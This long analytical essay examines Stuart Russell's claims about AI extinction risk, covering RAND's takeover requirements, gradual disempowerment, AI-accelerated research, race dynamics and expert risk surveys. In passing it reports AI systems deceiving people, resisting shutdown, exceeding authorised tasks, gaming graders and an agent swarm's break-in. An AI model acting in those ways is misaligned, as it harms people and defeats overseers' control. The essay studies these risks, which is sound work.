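Russell speaks of extinction, a much stronger claim than catastrophe. A disaster that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people alive, roughly as many as in the mid-1970s. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined three ways AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one.

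Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the study, explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer thinks the explosions, fallout and loss of sunlight would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. A disease comes closer to killing everyone, but one that killed 99.99 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive would still leave 820,000, many in isolated places. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to find and kill them as well.

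ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the study found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction, pandemics a bigger threat, and extinction caused by AI possible but extremely difficult. The Sociable emphasises that the study still expected considerable devastation if someone programmed AI to cause it and gave the AI access to critical systems and decision-making power.

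According to the RAND study, an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of important physical systems, persuaded people to help it or deceived them about what it was doing, and could survive without humans to maintain it. AI's skill at breaking into networks is a big step towards controlling physical systems, but its record in persuasion is mixed. No system is close to being able to survive without people. Power stations, chip factories and data centres all need human workers, so a system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity.

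The last requirement also affects Russell's coffee argument about self-preservation. If a machine resists shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve its goal, it has the same reason to keep alive the people who run the power stations. That reason would disappear once robots could replace them. The argument is therefore a reason to fear that machines will deceive people or take control from them long before it is a reason to fear that they will kill everyone.

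Russell's real disagreement with RAND is that he doesn't think a machine would have to aim at human extinction to cause it. People have driven many species extinct without intending to, by clearing land for other purposes. A superintelligent system that covered the planet with power stations and computers might do the same to people. The remote islands where people survive in RAND's analysis would offer little protection, because the machine would keep building for as long as the land was useful to it. But the machine would already have to be running the world's industry, so the scenario begins after people have lost control and leaves out how that would happen, which is what the RAND researchers were trying to establish.

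A superintelligent machine might also find a method that no RAND analyst thought of, and Vermeer's team did not rule extinction out. But someone who relies on unknown methods can no longer use particular routes as evidence, and has to defend the general claim that enough intelligence defeats any obstacle. The persuasion studies give a reason to doubt that claim, since AI that beat every class of human persuader still could not make people answer a text message.

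### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that catastrophe could come without an attack, if people lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do more. According to the paper, economies and governments now serve people reasonably well partly because of laws and elections, but mainly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot neglect human interests for very long without harming themselves.

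AI could weaken that dependence one job at a time. When people do nearly all the work, a general strike stops a country. If machines did 95 per cent of it, the same strike would stop only the remaining 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one funded by the output of machines would be in a similar position.

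The losses in different areas would reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich on AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and voters who got their news and companionship from AI systems might not object. Firms that kept their human managers and armies that waited for human decisions would fall behind. This could happen even if each system did what its owner asked, without resisting shutdown or deceiving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. At worst, people might lose the resources they need to live.

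There are good objections to this argument. People who own the machines, or who can vote to tax the owners, do not need wages to have influence. Children and pensioners do little paid work, and rich democracies look after them fairly well. AI systems that really served their users could also warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. But pensioners live among workers and voters on whom the state still depends, which weakens these objections. Oil states, usually Norway in this argument, show that a government can be generous without that dependence, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil.

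This route is more speculative as a threat to life than a cyberattack or an engineered disease, because it rests on a theory about why institutions serve people, which researchers cannot test in a sandbox. But it needs fewer assumptions to explain how control might slip away. It does not require a machine with a secret objective, and it fits what Russell was saying by August about a gradual transition. It also makes an off switch harder to rely on, because a society that depended on machines for its food, income and government might be unable to use even a perfectly working switch without severely disrupting all three.

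## Why companies keep going, and whether safety research can catch up

Russell accepts that people might build machines more capable than themselves and stay in control of them, but he doesn't expect companies to wait the ten years it could take to develop safeguards. His argument therefore depends on how fast AI research and safety research are moving, and on whether anyone can slow down despite the competition.

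### Two thresholds

In summer 2026 Russell discussed this timing on Futurology, a Berggruen Institute podcast. According to Gardels, who edits the institute's magazine, Noema, Russell described a "loss-of-control transition", after which people "no longer have a say in what happens". He said an earlier threshold comes when the time left before that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell said this threshold is much harder to perceive, and that most of the people he talks to believe we have already passed it.

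People could miss the earlier threshold because it can pass years before the loss-of-control transition. As a hypothetical example, if the transition were coming in 2040 and the control problem needed ten years of work that nobody had started, the threshold would pass in 2030.

| Year | Years until loss of control | Years of safety work needed | Can the work finish in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14 | 10 | Yes, with four years to spare |
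| 2030 | 10 | 10 | Only just |
| 2031 | 9 | 10 | No |
| 2040 | 0 | 10 | No |

Nothing unusual happens between 2030 and 2031. The new systems are a little better than the old ones, people can still switch them off, and anyone who predicted trouble looks wrong. In reality people don't know the numbers in the two middle columns either, because they can't tell when the transition will come until they have gone through it, or how long the safety work will take until it is finished.

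A change of pace can have the same effect. Suppose safety researchers start at once, in 2026, and expect to finish in 2036. If AI research then doubles in speed, the remaining 14 years of progress take seven, and the transition comes in 2033. People pass the earlier threshold on the day research speeds up, although no machine has become more dangerous. If safety research doubles in speed too, it finishes in 2031, in time after all. With *C* years of AI progress and *S* years of safety work left at the old pace, and with the two kinds of research now running *v* and *w* times as fast, safety research finishes too late when

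*C*/*v* < *S*/*w*.

In the example, this happens if AI research speeds up by more than 1.4 times as much as safety research does.

People can also undo the mistake until control is lost, because slowing AI research or speeding up safety research would restore the margin. This is the basic argument for a pause. Russell's informal poll is weak evidence that the margin is gone, since the people he talks to are probably more worried than most researchers.

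### AI that builds AI

The most worrying source of a speed-up is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human involvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, described how far this had progressed. They wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

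Some of their evidence concerns the amount of code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark admit that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude's share was above 90 per cent in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These later figures make the overstatement clearer, because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's engineers became more than five times as productive in a single summer.

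Employees' own estimates have problems too. In March, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026) had little confidence in a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. Russell told Handelsblatt in January that some independent studies had found developers feeling more productive without being so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a reason to doubt the fourfold estimate, arguing that a boost of that size would bring very powerful AI much closer. Its rough guess is that working about five times faster would double the overall pace of AI progress.

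The tests of research skill are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, misreads this as Claude running its own code 52 times faster. Favaro and Clark warn that the figure does not represent a speed-up in real training.

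To test judgement, they took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

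This matters because the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work eight times faster and people do the rest at their old pace. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the original time, which makes it about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

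By September Anthropic had a measure that covered more than code. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging its own contribution. The rise is more convincing than the level, because ratings that overstated Claude's share in August would have overstated it in February too.

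### How much faster

The best outside check comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

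*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less.

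In the invented timeline, if AI research ran 1.9 times as fast and safety research did not speed up, the transition would come in a little over seven years, well before the ten years of safety work were done. At 1.4 times, the two would finish together, and at 1.1 times, the safety work would be done more than two years before the transition.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it also withholds the information outsiders would need to notice that time was running out. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also said those models might already have crossed the company's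 own early-warning threshold.

AI-led research is not the only reason for the quicker pace. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the speedup to April 2024, long before Claude led any significant amount of research, and noted that the timing roughly matched the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

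### The breakthroughs and the bubble

In January, Russell forecast only a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs would arrive before the bubble burst. He expected it to burst because revenue from AI at its current level could not justify the enormous investments.

Revenue has since grown very fast. OpenAI's annual rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, and the company expected a profitable third quarter, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026). This growth weakens Russell's reasoning but doesn't refute it. Annual rates scale up a short period's revenue to a full year, and even growth this fast may not cover the cost of the data centres. The models that earned the money were also better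 than January's, so Russell could still have been right about what the January models would earn.

His forecast is hard to judge because he gave no date and did not say what the missing ideas were. Favaro and Clark suggest that progress may depend less on new ideas than he thinks. In their view, paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say Claude now does this kind of work well, but concede that nobody knows whether current methods can produce the judgement needed to choose good problems.

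The forecast is consistent with what Russell said in the summer. If the control problem takes ten years to solve and AGI is nine years away, people are already too late. A crash would delay AGI and give safety researchers more time, although it would presumably cut their budgets too.

### The race as a game

Russell told AFP in February that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them, The Jakarta Post reported. On the podcast he called their situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard two-player version, a company and its rival face the same choice of whether to race towards more capable AI or pause. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company.

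| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause does not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

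If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the winner would be left with a machine it could not control, a company whose rival pauses does better by pausing too. Once both have paused, neither has a reason to start again. But a company whose rival races should still race, so two companies that distrust each other can remain stuck in the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

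The trust has to be strong. If the company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is the better choice when

3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 0.8. More rivals make this harder. If there are five, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that they all pause is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. That is too low if a single racer is enough to spoil the pause.

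Even in the original dilemma, companies can sometimes keep a pause going if they face the same choice every year. Suppose a company that breaks the pause gets 4 once, and then 2 every year because its rival races from then on. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, keeping the pause is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so the companies do not have to be very patient. But they must be able to see what the other is doing, and Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A company also has little reason to fear retaliation if it expects the first AGI to settle the race for good.

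Russell said on the podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both wanted to stop, but only if everyone else agreed to. Executives who really would stop if the others did are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would keep racing even if all its rivals stopped. In June, Anthropic took roughly the position Russell described, when Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

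The difference affects what would end the race. In an assurance game, companies mostly need a reliable way to check on one another, while in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to make racing alone less profitable. Russell's point about investors suggests that both games may be going on at once. A chief executive might sincerely prefer a joint pause while the shareholders, who can replace the chief executive, would rather win. Executives' statements are also weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by persuading its rivals that it was willing to stop.

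### The September call to slow down

In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* (February 2026), Russell said a chief executive had told him that the race's best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because that would get governments to regulate. On the podcast, he said the alternative was that governments would do nothing until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark or ask how seriously it was meant.

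The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a small test of this prediction. It killed nobody and did little economic damage, but it helped change at least one executive's mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were the break-in and the faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one behind the break-in could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

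Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This is useful in the assurance game because evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down.

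His rivals answered the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman soon promised to let evaluators in too. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

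Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg has a point when customers can see and suffer from a failure, since few people would keep paying for an agent that deletes their files. The market works less well when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, which was not a customer in OpenAI's test, and it would not work at all if nobody survived the failure.

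David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that ask for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A slowdown that kept everyone in place would suit the leader best. This doesn't make Amodei wrong or insincere, but his support is weaker evidence than the same statement from a company in fourth place would be. Musk's support is stronger evidence, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

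Competition from China limits how much any of them would slow down. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would pull ahead. He treats a pause among American companies as an assurance game in which one important player has not agreed to anything. Goldstein noticed that Anthropic's June paper did not mention China.

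The government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So an incident far smaller than Chernobyl was enough to get a promise from the companies, but not the binding regulation the unnamed executive had in mind.

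Amodei's position is also further from Russell's than the podcast suggests. Russell had described him as someone who thinks "we have to stop", but by November, at least, Amodei wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

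### Holding a model back

OpenAI has shown that a company can refuse to release a model while its rivals carry on. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

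Russell had imagined an executive announcing that the company would release nothing until it had solved the control problem. In his telling, the company would go out of business and the investors would fire the executive. OpenAI gave up much less. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited weeks for an improved model, and the control problem was still unsolved. OpenAI's decision to withhold the earlier model shows that competition doesn't force companies to release everything they build, but it is weak evidence about whether a company could survive a pause of several years.

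Goldstein reports that Anthropic also withheld a model, Mythos Preview, from release in April because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff were already using it, and in the March survey they credited it with quadrupling their output. A company can protect the public from a dangerous model and still use it to build the next one, so withholding a release does little to slow recursive self-improvement. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face break-in, when it paused some training and held back its largest planned run. Holding back training does slow the race, but it is much harder for outsiders to see than a withheld release.

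### Can safety research keep up?

Russell said that people in the companies tell him they don't know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it". The second claim is wrong if taken literally, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish research on aligning and monitoring their models. It is fairer as a complaint about priorities, or about the lack of work on designs that would come with a guarantee.

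AI might speed up this research too. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

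The agents did well where they had a score to aim for. Much AI research has one, such as a program's speed or a benchmark result, but safety research often doesn't. A model that recognises a test can score well on safety without being safe, and o3's training showed that a model can learn to please its grader. People therefore have to check whether a safety result means what it appears to mean, and by Amdahl's law, that checking limits how much AI can help.

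Suppose AI can speed up 80 per cent of ordinary AI research tenfold, but only half of safety research. AI research as a whole then runs about 3.6 times faster, and safety research about 1.8 times faster. In the invented timeline, loss of control was 14 years away at the old pace, and the safety work needed ten. At the new speeds, loss of control would come in 3.9 years and the safety work would take 5.5, so it would finish too late despite having sped up.

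Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers use the time well. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about how an agent goes wrong from the weak models of that time, whereas current models give them many useful cases to study. This is a good reason to expect more from safety research now than three years ago. In the example, two extra years would be enough, but one would not. However, the example assumes that the problem needs ten years of work. If it needed twenty, the safety work would take 11 years even at the faster pace, and an extra year or two would make very little difference.

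## How likely extinction is, and who disputes it

AI has never wiped out a civilisation, so nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from past cases, and every estimate is a judgement. On 2 December 2025, ahead of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers questioning Russell under oath asked whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". He called that "the right question", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He answered with other people's figures, said he didn't know where they came from, and argued that they were all far higher than people should accept.

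### Whose numbers they are

One figure Russell mentioned was 25 per cent. PC Gamer reports that he attributed it to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which may be a slip for Dario Amodei, whose own estimates go up to 25 per cent. Russell added that Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, were "all in this range".

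Some of their estimates include catastrophes short of extinction. In 2023 Amodei gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which could describe a disaster that most people survive. Bengio's 20 per cent, from the same year, was for AI that "turns out catastrophic". He told Australia's ABC that he had assumed about an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, so his figure would roughly double if it were certain to be built.

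The 50 per cent figure comes from Hinton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes it to him, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton has explained that his own estimate is above 50 per cent, but that he usually quotes a lower number to allow for colleagues who are less worried. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years.

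Hassabis and Pichai fit the range less well because neither gave a figure of his own on Lex Fridman's podcast. Hassabis said in 2025 that a number would imply more precision than anybody has, though he did not think the risk negligible. Pichai called the underlying risk fairly high.

Russell's list also leaves out the extremes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent and LeCun below 0.01 per cent. It warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean a permanent loss of power, which makes the estimates in any such list hard to compare.

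### The resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate, saying there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He said this after Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Some commentators have since credited the estimate to Coxon.

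Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate matters because he was defending his employer, which he said was "trying its best", whereas people who have just quit in protest can be expected to put the danger high. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he also said that current risks were low and that the 10 per cent applied to a future without proper safeguards, so the estimate is partly a warning about what happens if people do nothing. When the BBC asked Hinton about the estimate on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable".

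### What the surveys asked

The people Russell names are famous partly because of their warnings, so surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks. In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question.

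| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers don't quite fit together. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median is twice as high. Much of the jump occurs because people favour round numbers. The share answering 10 per cent or more rose by only four percentage points, but that was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. The median should not be given much weight when such a small shift in answers can double it.

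The answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, for the version of the question with 1,321 answers, the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent between outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Even on that assumption, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 per cent. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

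They were also asked about a 2014 version of Russell's King Midas problem, in which a machine does what people literally request and ignores what they meant. 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on at the time. Many researchers may not know the argument about off switches. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind that argument.

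Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea, and that the survey's backers belong to a movement already worried about it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that the result came from worried researchers volunteering, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

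O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researchers came from over 90 countries and were answering an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" This result is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone who puts extinction at 5 per cent can still worry more about faked videos, which are certain to exist. False information caused the most concern in the 2023 survey, too.

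### What forecasters think

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, are much less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 per cent. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and a record of predicting elections and wars a year or two away is weak evidence of skill at forecasting something unprecedented over eight decades.

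The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group's estimate moved far towards the other's. They had read much the same evidence, so most of the gap must come from how they judged it.

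The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its newest survey, in which experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts it at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The second scenario is close to a forecast conditional on AGI. The same experts would presumably give a lower number for extinction, since the catastrophe they were asked about could leave nine-tenths of people alive. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

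People who ask a chatbot will get a more settled answer than any of these groups gives. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models overwhelmingly gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, so their answers are not new evidence about the risk. The answers could mislead users into thinking that experts agree.

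### One in 100 million a year

Russell's own argument is about how much risk people should accept, rather than which estimate is right. In the deposition, he said that the risk from AGI should be no greater than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The number presumably comes from asteroids the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs, which hit the Earth about once in 100 million years. In practice this differs little from the zero he suggested to Handelsblatt in January, since humanity would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next million years.

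To compare an estimate with this limit, one has to turn it into a yearly risk. If the total risk over *n* years is *P* and every year is equally dangerous, the yearly risk is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For 20 per cent over ten years, *q* is 1 − 0.8^0.1, or about 2.2 per cent, which is 2.2 million times Russell's limit.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over ten years | 2.2% | 2,200,000 |
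| 10% over ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 1,050,000 |
| 5% over 100 years (median AI researcher) | 0.051% | 51,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters in 2022) | 0.0049% | 4,900 |
| 0.12% by 2100 (the sceptical group) | 0.0016% | 1,600 |

Russell has been careless with the units. At a conference in Munich, he compared the tolerable risk of one in 100 million with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, and concluded that we are off by a factor of 10 million, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*. But the first figure is a yearly risk and the second is a total risk. If the one in ten covers a decade, the factor is about a million, and if a century, about 100,000. The mistake hardly weakens his case, because even the sceptical group's estimate is more than a thousand times the tolerable risk.

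The limit itself is easier to dispute. People didn't choose the risk from asteroids and gain nothing from it, whereas AI might cure diseases. With 8.2 billion people alive, an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year amounts to 82 expected deaths a year. If advanced AI saved a million lives a year, someone who simply weighed lives saved against expected deaths would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 0.012 per cent (1 million divided by 8.2 billion).

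That is 12,000 times looser than Russell's limit, and a risk of 2.2 per cent a year would still exceed it about 180 times over. The median AI researcher's estimate would exceed it about fourfold. But the superforecasters' estimate would pass. So Russell's comparison settles the matter for anyone who believes the figures he quotes, while anyone who sides with the superforecasters also has to decide how to weigh the benefits. (The calculation counts only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will want a much stricter limit.)

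A further problem is that nobody could show that an AI system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million. Russell's model is nuclear power. He says people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. If a reactor has three independent safeguards and each fails once in a hundred emergencies, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. The same calculation doesn't work for AI, because developers don't know how often their safeguards fail and the failures would not be independent. A capable system that tried to get past one safeguard would probably try to get past them all.

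A developer therefore couldn't pass Russell's test today even if its system were perfectly safe. Critics can fairly call that an impossible standard. Russell would answer that developers should fail the test, because a company that can't explain how its product works shouldn't risk everyone's lives on it. The number matters less than who has the burden of proof, and Russell wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe.

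### The extinction argument in court

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding promise to work as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit. His lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness, and OpenAI tried to exclude him. In its motion, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that had clashed with OpenAI before, pointed out that Sam Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2015 Altman had predicted that AI would probably bring about "the end of the world".

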